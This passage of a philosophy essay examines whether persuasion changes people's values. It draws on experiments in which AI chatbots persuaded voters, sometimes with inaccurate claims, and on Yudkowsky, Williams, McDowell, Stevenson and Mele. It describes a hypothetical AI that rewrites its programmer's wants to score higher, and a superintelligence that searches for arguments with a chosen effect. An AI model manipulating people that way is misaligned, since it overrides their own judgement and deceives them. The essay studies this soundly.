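Support for candidates seems harder to shift than support for policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, much less than the shifts in the policy experiments but more than political advertising usually achieves. Scientific American reports more striking results from similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In Massachusetts, the shift on legalising psychedelic drugs reached double figures. The conversations differed in other ways too, but the order of these effects is what we would expect if arguments have the most effect where people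 have not yet made up their minds.

A third set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In text conversations about ten British policy questions, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. Canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, ordinary members of the public by 4.7, and language models by about 14. Of the people who talked to a model and initially opposed the stance it argued for, 48 per cent ended up supporting it.

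That last figure is relevant to any idealised-preference theory that counts listening to arguments as part of reflection, because almost half of these opponents changed sides within about 15 minutes. But a small move, such as from 45 to 55, can be enough to cross the midpoint of a scale, and most of the movement did not last.

| Experiment | What people rated | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
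|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with a policy stance | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42% of one model's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Preference between two candidates | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: language models | Agreement with a policy stance | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
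| The same experiments: human persuaders | Agreement with a policy stance | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero |

The last two rows include only the people who answered again later, so the effects differ slightly from the figures for everyone. After a median of ten months, about a seventh of the language models' effect remained. Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain what remained, because people would have had to remember months later which answer the researchers wanted. But most of the change followed the pattern that the settled dispositions model predicts, in which people move away from their usual answer and then return to it.

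### The part played by facts

The language models persuaded people mainly when they supplied a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models were less persuasive than this baseline when told to use deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences, or moral reframing, which appeals to values they already hold. Feinberg and Willer had found that moral reframing worked on conservatives who opposed environmental laws.

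Telling the models about the person they were talking to also made little difference. In some conditions the model received the participant's written explanation of her view, and in others it was trained on details such as age and party. The average gain from these methods was 0.43 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customised to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If an argument had to fit a person's particular values to work, we would expect tailoring to help more. However, a model can learn something about a person's values from the conversation itself, which would make advance information less useful.

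The 2026 experiments give more direct evidence that the number of claims matters. The language models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the models made about 12, and their advantage over the best human group disappeared. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and machine, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how much people's views changed. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

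People who change their minds because of information have learned something only if the information was true. In the 2025 experiments, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when persuasiveness rose. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Vargiu and Nai note that in the American election experiments, the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, and the same was true in the other countries. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument can also mislead by leaving things out, even when every claim in it is accurate.

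The falsehoods do not seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. However, the falsehoods did not put people off either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the hearer's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also did as much as true ones to make people feel they had learned a lot.

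This weakens DellaVigna and Gentzkow's argument that listening cannot, on average, leave a rational hearer worse off. The people in these experiments did not know who or what they were talking to, and they seem to have made little allowance for false claims. So a change that works through beliefs does not necessarily improve them, though a correction might still undo it.

Even when factual claims change people's beliefs, learning may not be the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that more claims might persuade because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to a particular listener, or because people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the first is much like learning. The second could easily involve values. "Half of this country's wealth is inherited" is a checkable claim, but a speaker may use it to get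 Ana to see inheritance as a question of fairness, and researchers counting claims would record it as information either way.

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) examines persuasion outside the laboratory, using debates on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes her mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded her. The researchers used language models to label the replies by strategy, then looked at which strategies predicted a delta. Conceding points was the best predictor of success, followed by showing empathy. Attacking the poster's assumptions predicted failure, as did using logic and evidence, though more weakly.

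These results need not contradict the experiments. Almost everyone on the forum uses logic and evidence, so knowing that a reply uses them does little to predict whether it will persuade. A commenter may also find it easier to concede something to a poster who is already changing their mind, in which case the concession is a result of persuasion, not a cause. The experiments are better evidence about causes because they assigned strategies at random. The forum's advantage is that its users choose what to argue about and aren't paid to do it.

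### Studies that measure values

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* uses the same forum and is unusual in measuring values separately from the outcome. The researchers used a language model to record which of 19 values the writer of each comment endorsed or opposed. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes achievement and concern for people in general. The researchers could then calculate how much a poster's and a commenter's values differed, counting only the values both had expressed.

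In the first exchange, this distance did not reliably predict whether the commenter would earn a delta, but by the end of the conversation, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 32 per cent lower odds of earning one. The researchers suggest that successful commenters gradually put more emphasis on values the poster has expressed. If so, their arguments worked by appealing to the poster's existing values, and the poster need not have acquired new ones.

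The figures also fit the possibility that persuasion produced the agreement about values at the end. The final measure covers everything both people said, including what the poster wrote as she was being won over, and a poster who has just accepted an argument from fairness is likely to say something favourable about fairness. The agreement may even reflect a change in the poster's values, which is the possibility that matters most here. To find out, one would want to know what the poster said weeks later in discussions of other subjects. The researchers compared what commenters said with their own contributions elsewhere and found no sign that successful ones had departed further from the values they usually expressed, but they did not make the same comparison for the posters.

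A delta is also a rough measure of persuasion. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish posters who abandon their view, those who modify it, and those who only admit that the other side has made a good point, but all three may award a delta. Someone may also express a value in an argument without holding it. If Ana talks about fairness because her friend has been talking about it, a language model reading the transcript would count fairness as one of her values.

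Studies that ask people about their values years apart avoid some of these problems, and they suggest that values may follow politics. In *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005), Paul Goren found that Americans' party loyalty predicted the values they later reported, rather than the reverse. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith found something similar for ideology and moral values in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019). If these findings are right, the friend's passing remark about Ana's party may change her values more in the long run than his question about children's prospects. She might support the tax because her party does, and only later come to think of herself as someone who cares a great deal about equal chances.

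This would count against the idea that Ana's values underlie her politics and that arguments bring them out. But one thing can predict later changes in another without causing them, a well-known problem when researchers can measure the first more accurately than the second. Suppose Ana's concern for equal chances never changes, and that it led her to join her party at twenty. A survey can record her party almost perfectly, but it measures her concern for equality with a few questions that she answers differently on different days. If she happens to score low one year, her party membership is a sign that she cares about equality more than her score suggests, and it correctly predicts that her next score will be higher. Her party will then seem to be changing her values, even though she joined it because of them.

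Statistical models that estimate the error in each measure can reduce this problem. But they cannot account for what happened before the first interview, when people's party loyalty and values may have formed together under their parents' influence. Even if party loyalty comes first, it might change people's values by exposing them to one side's arguments for years, or by making some opinions uncomfortable to hold. Goren's and Hatemi's results would look the same in both cases, but an idealised-preference theory would presumably treat them differently.

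### From attitudes to ends

The experiment closest to Ben's case is from 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a language model increased it by about 21 pence. People who give money to help strangers' children might seem to have come to care about them.

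However, the researchers had told the model to explain what individual donations achieve, and someone who already cared about children could give more after learning that a small sum does some good. Her donation would then reflect a belief about means. The researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation, whereas Ben keeps paying more for his food. If many of the donors had acquired a new end, we would expect to see at least some effect on the second donation, although a modest effect in a few people could have gone undetected.

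Such people don't show up in the averages from any of these experiments. The language models' remaining effect of 1.9 points on policy attitudes could mean that everyone had moved by 1.9 points, or that about 4 people in 100 had moved by 50 points and the rest had gone back to where they started. It would be strange to say anyone had new values in the first case, but in the second a few people may have had an experience like Ben's. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask each person often enough to separate a lasting change from the ordinary unsteadiness that Keswani and colleagues found.

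The fading of an attitude is also ambiguous evidence about a person's values. Ana might go back to opposing the tax because her values never changed and the conversation only made her think more about fairness for a while. Or she might have forgotten the facts that connected her values to the tax, in which case her attitude straight after the conversation may have better expressed what she cares about. An idealised-preference theory that imagines people with full information would not treat forgetting as a reason to prefer the later attitude.

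Researchers could better separate ends from attitudes with existing methods. They could give people a standard values questionnaire some weeks before a conversation about inheritance tax, so that the two did not seem connected, and again months afterwards. They could also apply the tests suggested for Ana, by correcting the persuader's false claims and asking about policies the conversation never mentioned. In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies they had discussed, so they would have missed a new concern that had spread to other issues.

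Even a study like this would test the effect of only one conversation, and the median conversation in the 2026 policy experiments lasted 14 minutes. The persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. The researchers also leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The reflection that idealised-preference theories appeal to is more like years of argument than one short conversation. The closest evidence comes from the panel studies, which follow people through years of ordinary political life but do not record which arguments they heard.

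## The view that a person's values already include their response to arguments

Suppose researchers followed Ana for years and found that she had come to care about equal chances for their own sake, in matters well beyond tax, and that correcting her factual mistakes made no difference. By the tests suggested earlier, her values changed. Ana might still say that she had been true to herself throughout, because she was always someone whom that argument would persuade. On this view, a person's values include both what she cares about now and her dispositions to be moved by some considerations and not by others.

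Ben's case shows why one might want to count a person's response to arguments among their values. We can't tell from a list of what he cared about beforehand which way his colleague's question would move him, but we could tell from a description that covered how he responds to arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a view of this kind in a series of blog posts in 2008, four years after he proposed coherent extrapolated volition.

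### A fixed question

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a programmer who tells an AI to do what he wants. The AI gives an outcome 20 points if he weakly wants X and there are 20 units of it, and 60 points if he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of it. If X is hard to make and Y is something plentiful, such as iron atoms, the AI scores highest by altering the programmer so that he strongly wants iron. Forbidding the AI to alter him doesn't solve the problem, because talking to people also alters them, so the AI could no longer speak to him.

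Yudkowsky explains what has gone wrong by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, while the other works out what it will itself display. The first can make a mistake, because only 5 is correct, but the second can't, because if it displayed 7, then 7 would be correct. The AI resembles the second calculator, since any wish it gives the programmer becomes the wish it was supposed to satisfy.

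Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the first. Ana asks herself how to tax inheritance fairly, and her answer can be wrong. If she were only asking what she will end up supporting, her friend could not help her find a better answer, and wearing her down would work as well as reasoning with her.

Ana's question, unlike the calculator's, is too long and too deeply buried in her mind for her to state. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky describes such a question as a huge computation that covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also specifies "those moral arguments, those justifications, that would sway me if I heard them". He can then treat his present values as an approximation of those he would have after hearing all the arguments, so far as the arguments lead anywhere coherent.

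But Yudkowsky doesn't count everything that would change his mind as part of his values. He imagines being slipped a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but he says it still wouldn't be right. We could treat "right" as a function with two inputs, Right(person, situation), which applies the person's current standards to the situation. If the person were the drugged Yudkowsky, killing would count as right. He instead uses the word for a function with one input, Right(situation), which has the standards built in, so changing his brain doesn't change what the word refers to. Similarly, doors wouldn't become taller if everyone agreed to use "metre" for half its present length.

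A fixed question can have an answer that nobody has worked out yet. In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008), Yudkowsky describes someone who counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other. She can then work out that there are 1,957 pebbles without looking at them again. He compares her to someone who sees a man whipping a slave and thinks nothing of it, but later imagines himself in the slave's place and decides that slavery is wrong. Both people already had the means of reaching their answers. A pill that changed someone's values would be more like a cosmic ray that hits a calculator and makes it display 1,959.

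Yudkowsky accepts that arguments can change what a person cares about for its own sake, and even what she counts as an argument. So he can agree that Ana has acquired a new value, but he denies that she has acquired a new standard, because the computation that led her to the value was hers from the beginning.

People can therefore be wrong about what their own standards imply. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) gives the example of Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. He may have a false belief about what fetuses are aware of, and correcting it might change his view of the means but not his ends. He may be confused about consciousness, and a clearer understanding would lead him to state different general rules about who counts as a person. Or he may have rejected his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still affects how he weighs considerations.

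### Mary's selfishness

*Morality as Fixed Computation* is a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested that, in Yudkowsky's view, "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and said that "I should do X" means that X answers a fixed question about saving people, having more fun and so on.

In the comments, Ord asked where this question, which he called Q_P for a person P, comes from. He wondered whether it was what P would want after hearing the best arguments. He also asked whether, if P's preferences later changed, she had meant something different by "should" before the change or had been wrong at one of the two times. Yudkowsky replied that Q_P is a starting state that includes a specification of how it changes. He used EV_Q_P, where EV stands for extrapolated volition, for what results when those changes are complete.

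Ord then described Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no others would change her values. He asked whether Q_Mary was "What maximises Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes both the selfish question and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. EV_Q_Mary may well be the question about the sum. He thought people's ordinary use of "should" already takes account of their responsiveness to moral argument, so he took "should" to refer to EV_Q_Mary.

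We can see what this adds by comparing Mary with Joan, an equally selfish woman whom no argument would move.

| | What she values now | What the arguments would do | The extrapolated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Her own pleasure | Bring her to value everyone's | What maximises the sum of pleasure? |
| Joan | Her own pleasure | Nothing | What maximises Joan's pleasure? |

A theory that respected only present ends would treat the two women alike. On Yudkowsky's view, Mary is already making a mistake when she ignores other people's pleasure, even if she never hears the arguments. Joan isn't making a mistake by her own standard, though Yudkowsky could still call her selfishness wrong by his.

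Ord also asked whether it would matter if Mary strongly opposed any change to her values. Yudkowsky called the question interesting but only partly answered it. He said that a person could reject a drug on moral grounds even though it would change what she wanted, and that some religious believers may value never changing. He would at least say that responsiveness to factual arguments is always valid, which he described as his own moral judgement. But Mary's change comes from moral arguments. If she opposes it, Q_Mary contains both a tendency to accept those arguments and a wish not to, and the definition of Q_Mary doesn't determine which should take precedence.

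### The argument in steps

Applied to Mary, Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When Mary asks what she should do, she is asking a fixed question, which is different from asking what she will end up wanting.
2. This question includes her responsiveness to argument as well as her present ends.
3. An argument that moves her through this responsiveness helps to answer the question, whereas a pill gives her a different question.
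4. So when an argument wins her over, her standard stays the same.

The pill is good evidence that we don't let our later wants decide everything. One commenter objected that people change their desires to make them easier to satisfy, for instance by studying ascetic philosophies, and that few would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that these people change what they want as a means but keep their ends. That seems right for the vegetable juice, but perhaps not for every ascetic.

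However, the pill example doesn't show that a single fixed question lies behind Mary's judgements. She might refuse a pill that would make her kill simply because she wants there to be no killing, including in futures where she would enjoy it. This explanation requires only that she judge the future by her present ends, not that her standard include arguments she hasn't heard.

The philosopher Richard Chappell asked what makes it true that someone's brain is working on one idealised question rather than another, since the physical facts about the brain seem to fit several. We can say what question a calculator is meant to answer because people design it to do arithmetic, but nobody designed Mary to answer a moral question. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* treats a calculator's error as a departure from somebody's model of it, so we need to ask whose model of Mary to use. Another reader pointed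 out that someone who doubts a calculator can lay out pebbles and count them, but that we can check a moral answer only by consulting other minds.

In reply, one reader said that physical facts never fully determine which model of a thing is correct, yet engineers still build bridges that stay up. But a bridge may fall down if engineers use a bad model, whereas we would have no such obvious sign that our model of Mary's standard was bad.

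### Whether any change would count

The step that includes Mary's responsiveness in her standard risks being trivial. However Mary reacts to something, she must already have been disposed to react that way. If a pill makes her want to kill, she was always disposed to want to kill after taking it. If her standard included every such disposition, nothing could change it, which would be the same defect as in Stigler and Becker's assumption of stable tastes.

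Yudkowsky avoids this result by including only some dispositions. *The Meaning of Right* includes what counts as an argument in the computation, and a pill that works without giving Mary a reason is not an argument by her standard. The view is no longer trivial, because it implies that a drugged Mary has lost her old standard. But it works only if we can separate the dispositions that belong to her standard from the other dispositions of her brain.

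In *Seq Rerun: Morality as Fixed Computation* (2012), a later discussion of the exchange, a reader suggested that Mary's sensitivity to moral arguments could be due to a bug in her brain, while the rest of her is content to be selfish. If so, the arguments affect her much as a pill would. Ord's description fits this version of Mary as well as one who sees the force of the arguments, because both start with the same end, hear the same words and finish with the same new end.

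We would have to know more about how the arguments change her mind. Perhaps she has always thought it unreasonable to treat two cases differently without being able to name a difference, and she realises from the arguments that she treats her own pleasure and other people's this way. Her change of mind then draws on a principle she already uses elsewhere. If instead the arguments worked only on certain days, or only in a certain tone of voice, we would probably call it a malfunction. This distinction helps with clear cases, but it makes her response part of her values because of its connection with the rest of her thinking, whereas responsiveness alone was supposed to be enough.

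Chappell raised the opposite worry, that Yudkowsky's view makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. Somebody who holds contradictory moral beliefs and has become impervious to argument would seem to be computing his morality correctly, contradictions included. The example of Bob suggests a partial reply. Bob can weigh the considerations wrongly because he is swayed by an influence that he himself considers invalid, even if he never finds this out. But the reply works only for people who hold some other standard by which the mistake counts as one. If Joan's selfishness fits everything else about her, Yudkowsky can say that it is wrong, but not that she has misread her own standard.

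### Which influences count, and who decides

Yudkowsky counts the argument as an approved influence and the pill as an unapproved one. Another commenter pressed him to explain the difference, since he was unwilling to define approved influences as those that would lead a person to hear and understand all the relevant arguments. Yudkowsky answered that learning a new fact is approved and taking a drug is not, and asked whether the commenter disagreed. He would have been happy to speak of "relevant" arguments too, but he thought the word already assumed a distinction between approved and unapproved influences, and that someone building an AI could not leave it undefined.

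These examples don't establish that changes caused by facts are always legitimate and changes caused by drugs never are. When the commenter doubted that Yudkowsky would want an AI to persuade him even by telling him only new facts, Yudkowsky agreed that there were some AIs he wouldn't trust to tell him true facts, and said there were others he would trust to give him drugs. He said that a human who tells you a true fact is helping you, but a superintelligent AI could search through an enormous number of sequences of arguments for one that had a chosen effect. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he also says that if he learned that brain damage had weakened his ability to care about other people, he would willingly take a pill to repair it. So a change that no argument produces can still be legitimate if the person's existing standard endorses it.

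The separation between approved and unapproved influences is therefore a moral judgement, as Yudkowsky says himself. This looks circular, because we need a moral judgement to carry out the extrapolation that is supposed to determine what Mary's moral judgements ought to be. Yudkowsky answers that we have to start with the standard she has now. We can't let EV_Q_Mary determine its own definition, since the computation would then either run for ever or allow any output, like a calculator built to work out what it will display. *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) adds that a mind with no knowledge of morality would have no reason to expect one procedure to find it rather than another. Everyone who reasons about morality has to begin with some moral judgements, and can use some of those judgements to criticise the others.

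This seems a good answer for somebody reflecting on her own values, but it is less satisfactory when one person extrapolates another's. Yudkowsky writes that an AI would learn EV_Q_P by looking at the person from within a framework he had defined, so Mary's extrapolated values would depend partly on his view of which influences are legitimate. Suppose Ana regards her party's support for the tax as good evidence, but the designer of the procedure regards any mention of parties as social pressure. If the designer removes it, he may reach a conclusion that Ana would not have reached by her own standards.

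Letting Ana's present standard decide would avoid this, but she may approve of influences that most of us would want to exclude. A cult leader's follower may sincerely believe that his saying something is a reason to believe it. By her present standard, an extrapolation in which he spoke to her every day would be a great improvement on her ordinary life. A designer who excluded the leader would be imposing their own standard on her, although probably a better one.

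### Approval at every step

Ord also asked Yudkowsky whether two good changes could make a bad one. Mary might change from one standard to a second that is good by the first, and then to a third that is good by the second but not by the first.

Suppose Ana values a fairer outcome at 10. At any time, she approves of changing that number by up to 3 points, but would regard a larger change as losing her sense of proportion. She moves from 10 to 13, then to 16, then to 19. She approved of each change when it happened, but at the start she would have rejected both 16 and 19. Enough changes of this size could take her any distance from 10.

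Yudkowsky replied that this is progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. Giving an earlier self a veto over the final result would prevent most moral progress. An ancient slave-owner might have rejected abolition if it were proposed directly, yet accepted each of a series of arguments that led to it. Tom McCabe, another commenter, made a similar point against a reader who refused to take seriously any moral argument from people reprogrammed to love murder. He asked whether that reader would also have refused to hear our arguments against slavery if he had travelled forward in time from 1800.

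But we already believe that abolition was an improvement, so we easily accept the steps that led to it. Ana could equally approve of each step in a series that took her from opposing cruelty to enjoying it. A persuader who knew how large a change she would accept at once could deliberately lead her through such a series.

It matters why the earlier self rejects the result. The slave-owner may reject abolition because he hasn't yet heard the arguments, in which case his veto is no better informed than Alfred's wish to make his robot puppy happy. But a person may also understand that a series of arguments would win her over, and object to that. Ana could say on the first evening that she doesn't want to become someone who would sacrifice every family farm for a slightly fairer society, however reasonable each step might seem at the time. Yudkowsky's reply about the Greeks deals with the slave-owner's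 objection but not Ana's, for the same reason that he had no full answer when Ord asked about a Mary who opposes being changed.

### One question or many

If "right" refers to each speaker's own computation, different people may mean different things by it. Chappell argued that this makes moral disagreement impossible. On this view, when Bob says abortion is wrong, he says only that Bob's morality prohibits it, and Sally can agree with that while thinking abortion is permissible.

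Yudkowsky replied that Bob's morality is more like a short computer program that takes a very long time to run than a list of verdicts. Bob therefore can't simply look up what it prohibits, and Sally may know better than he does what it implies. Yudkowsky also thought that when two people argue, they usually assume they share a standard. Sally thinks most people would agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same arguments, and Bob thinks the same about his own view. If they do share a standard, at least one of them is wrong, but if they don't, they mean different things by the same word and are both wrong to think they disagree.

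Yudkowsky supports the assumption by appealing to what human minds have in common. If three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third. He concedes that a psychopath may insist on the whole pie, but says that fairness still means a third each. Even a psychopath shares our standard if, with full information, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky says we would have nothing to argue about with an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, but he reserves this claim for such beings.

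Allan Crossman, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, said that this was still relativism. In his view, what a given person's computation implies may be an objective matter, but one computation is more correct than another only by its own standards or somebody else's. Whether Crossman is right depends on what we mean by relativism. As the pill example shows, Yudkowsky doesn't think that killing becomes right for anyone who approves of it. But if two people's computations really differ, he has no neutral standard by which one of them is mistaken, and he accepts that no argument would persuade every possible mind.

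For human beings, then, much depends on how similarly people respond to argument. Coppock found that opposing groups changed their views in parallel, which offers some support for a common standard. But Yudkowsky needs such groups to converge eventually, after far more argument than any experiment can provide. It is also weak evidence that three people all think of dividing a pie equally when the question is one such as inheritance, where one person has baked the pie and wants to give it to her children.

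### Deliberation and conversion

Philosophers had discussed a similar idea before Yudkowsky. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to be motivated to do it. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. He has no reason to drink the mixture, because his motivation depends on a false belief.

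Williams interprets both motivation and deliberation broadly. A person's motivations include her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things. Deliberation includes finding means to ends, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, working out what would count as an enjoyable evening, and imagining what something would be like. Vivid imagination can create or destroy a desire. So Mary could have a reason to care about other people's pleasure even while she values only her own, if she could reach that concern by sound deliberation from one of her existing motivations, such as her dislike of arbitrary distinctions.

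This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that Q_Mary includes more than her present end. The main difference is that Williams requires a sound deliberative route, not just words that would in fact change her mind. He would therefore exclude the case in which Mary has a bug in her brain and arguments affect her without giving her a reason. But he admitted that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. He must judge what counts as deliberation, much as Yudkowsky must judge which influences to approve.

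Some people may be unable to reach a given conclusion by deliberating from the motivations they already have. Williams borrows the case of Owen Wingrave from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If nothing in Owen's motivations would lead him to want to enlist, however well he deliberated, Williams thinks the family are wrong to say he has a reason to. They can still call him ungrateful or wish he were different.

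John McDowell replied in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) that a person may have a reason that no deliberation from his existing motivations would reveal. Someone with a bad upbringing may be unable to see why cruelty matters, and may have no motivation that an argument could appeal to. He might still come to see it through something more like a conversion, which changes his outlook without deriving the new one from the old. In McDowell's view, the lack of a rational route to the new outlook doesn't show that he had no reason to care about cruelty before. After the conversion, he may be considering the matter correctly for the first time, as he would have all along if he had been brought up well.

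Joan is in this position. No argument moves her from selfishness to concern for others, but an illness or a friendship might. McDowell can say she would then see a reason she had always had. Yudkowsky would agree that she had improved by his own standard, but he would have to say that her standard had changed, unless her old one would have endorsed the change. McDowell's position seems closer to how some converts describe their lives. But it requires a standard of good upbringing that doesn't depend on what Joan cares about, and someone who gave her a pill could also claim that it had let her see a reason she already had.

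An idealised-preference theory can't easily use McDowell's solution. If only a conversion would make Joan care about others, and the theory counts the conversion as part of her idealisation, then an outside view of what she ought to see determines the result. A defender of the theory can admit that Joan would be a better person after her conversion, but he can't claim to be acting on her values if he brings it about.

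## Telling argument from manipulation and conversion

A defender of idealised preferences who doesn't count Joan's conversion as acting on her values must still say which changes do count. One approach is to look at what the persuader says and separate giving reasons from other uses of words. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed a well-known version of this approach between 1937 and 1944.

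### Reasons and persuasion

The emotivist Stevenson thought that people use moral words mainly to express and influence attitudes, and only partly to describe facts. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he gives the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, everyone would believe him and he would have no need to argue. If he meant that most people approve of it, he would have to back down on learning that few do. But he might insist even more strongly, because he would have more minds to change.

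The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson separated disagreement in belief, where people's beliefs cannot all be true, from disagreement in attitude, where their wishes cannot all be satisfied. On his view, people can agree about all the facts and still have something to argue about. A boy may accept everything his mother says about the dangers of football and still want to play. A union and a company arguing about wages usually disagree in both ways, since they may also have different beliefs about how much the cost of living has risen. Stevenson counted any state of being for or against something as an attitude, so his attitudes include values.

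He called the rational methods of settling such disagreements "Reason" and the nonrational ones "Persuasion", a much narrower use of the word than usual. In his sense, a reason is any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a statement affects what the hearer is for or against only if she believes it. Persuasion changes attitudes through other uses of language, such as the emotional force of a word.

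This distinction does not separate argument from manipulation. When Ana's friend tells her that her party backs the tax, he gives her a reason in Stevenson's sense, even if he mentions it only because he knows she hates to disagree with her side. He would also be giving her a reason if he had invented the exemption for farms. Asking her to picture an inheritance from the heir's side seems fair, but it would count as persuasion because it states no fact.

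Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, examined a less obvious method. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, so that people transfer their approval to something else. In his first example, people in an imaginary community admire anyone they call "cultured", meaning widely read and familiar with the arts. A speaker who cares more about imagination than learning tells them that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they will come to call different people cultured and admire them instead.

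Ana's friend could do the same with "fairness" by telling her that real fairness means all children start level. Someone who recorded her values as a list of words would write "fairness" both before and after, and might conclude that nothing had changed. Conversely, the label "death tax" refers to the same tax as "inheritance tax" but changes the feelings that go with it. Neither method requires a false statement, and a new definition can be a good argument. If Ana already calls it unfair when a teacher favours her friends' children, the friend may be showing her what she meant by the word all along.

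### MacIntyre's charge

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that emotivism erases any real distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative ways of treating people. He started from Kant's idea that treating someone as an end means offering her what one takes to be good reasons and leaving her to evaluate them, while treating her as a means is using whatever will move her. This distinction seems to require standards of good reasoning that don't depend on what either person feels. If moral language can only express one person's attitudes and change another's, then a friend who offers Ana "good reasons" is just using the kind of influence he prefers. R. M. Hare had a related worry. According to the New World Encyclopedia, he meant his 1952 theory to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged.

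An emotivist can reply that many distinctions remain without moral truths. It is a matter of fact whether the friend lied, whether he hid his purpose and whether Ana had a chance to assess what he said. The emotivist can also condemn manipulation. Stevenson wrote that he was only describing how the munitions maker used the word "good", and that on another occasion he would willingly join in making people disapprove of the man. Stevenson also denied that moral discussion has to be a contest, since two people may influence each other's aims and both benefit.

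MacIntyre could answer that the emotivist's condemnation is then one more attempt to influence people. Stevenson expected this kind of dissatisfaction. *That Simple, Indefinable, Nonnatural Property Good* (1982) quotes his reply to readers who want truth to guide them and not "mere influence". He said he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about.

MacIntyre's charge seems right about the distinction between Reason and Persuasion, which lets lies and social pressure count as reasons. It is weaker against emotivism in general. An emotivist and a believer in moral truth could agree on how Ana came to change her mind and which methods to condemn, and disagree only about what they are doing when they condemn them. Both would still have to decide which facts about her change of mind matter.

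### Four tests

Philosophers who write about autonomy have mostly looked for these facts in the person's history. Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day because she thinks philosophy is worth it. Beth reached different priorities by careful reflection, but her dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women now hold the same values with the same conviction, so we can't use their present values to explain why only Ann's seem to be her own.

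In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele proposes that a person is compelled to have a value if four conditions hold. She acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise what she cares about. As a result, she cannot in practice get rid of it. She did not arrange the bypassing herself, and she had no values of her own that would have supported the new one. Few political influences meet all four conditions, because people can usually drop a political conviction eventually. The bypassing condition is the most useful for Ana's case, and we can apply it separately.

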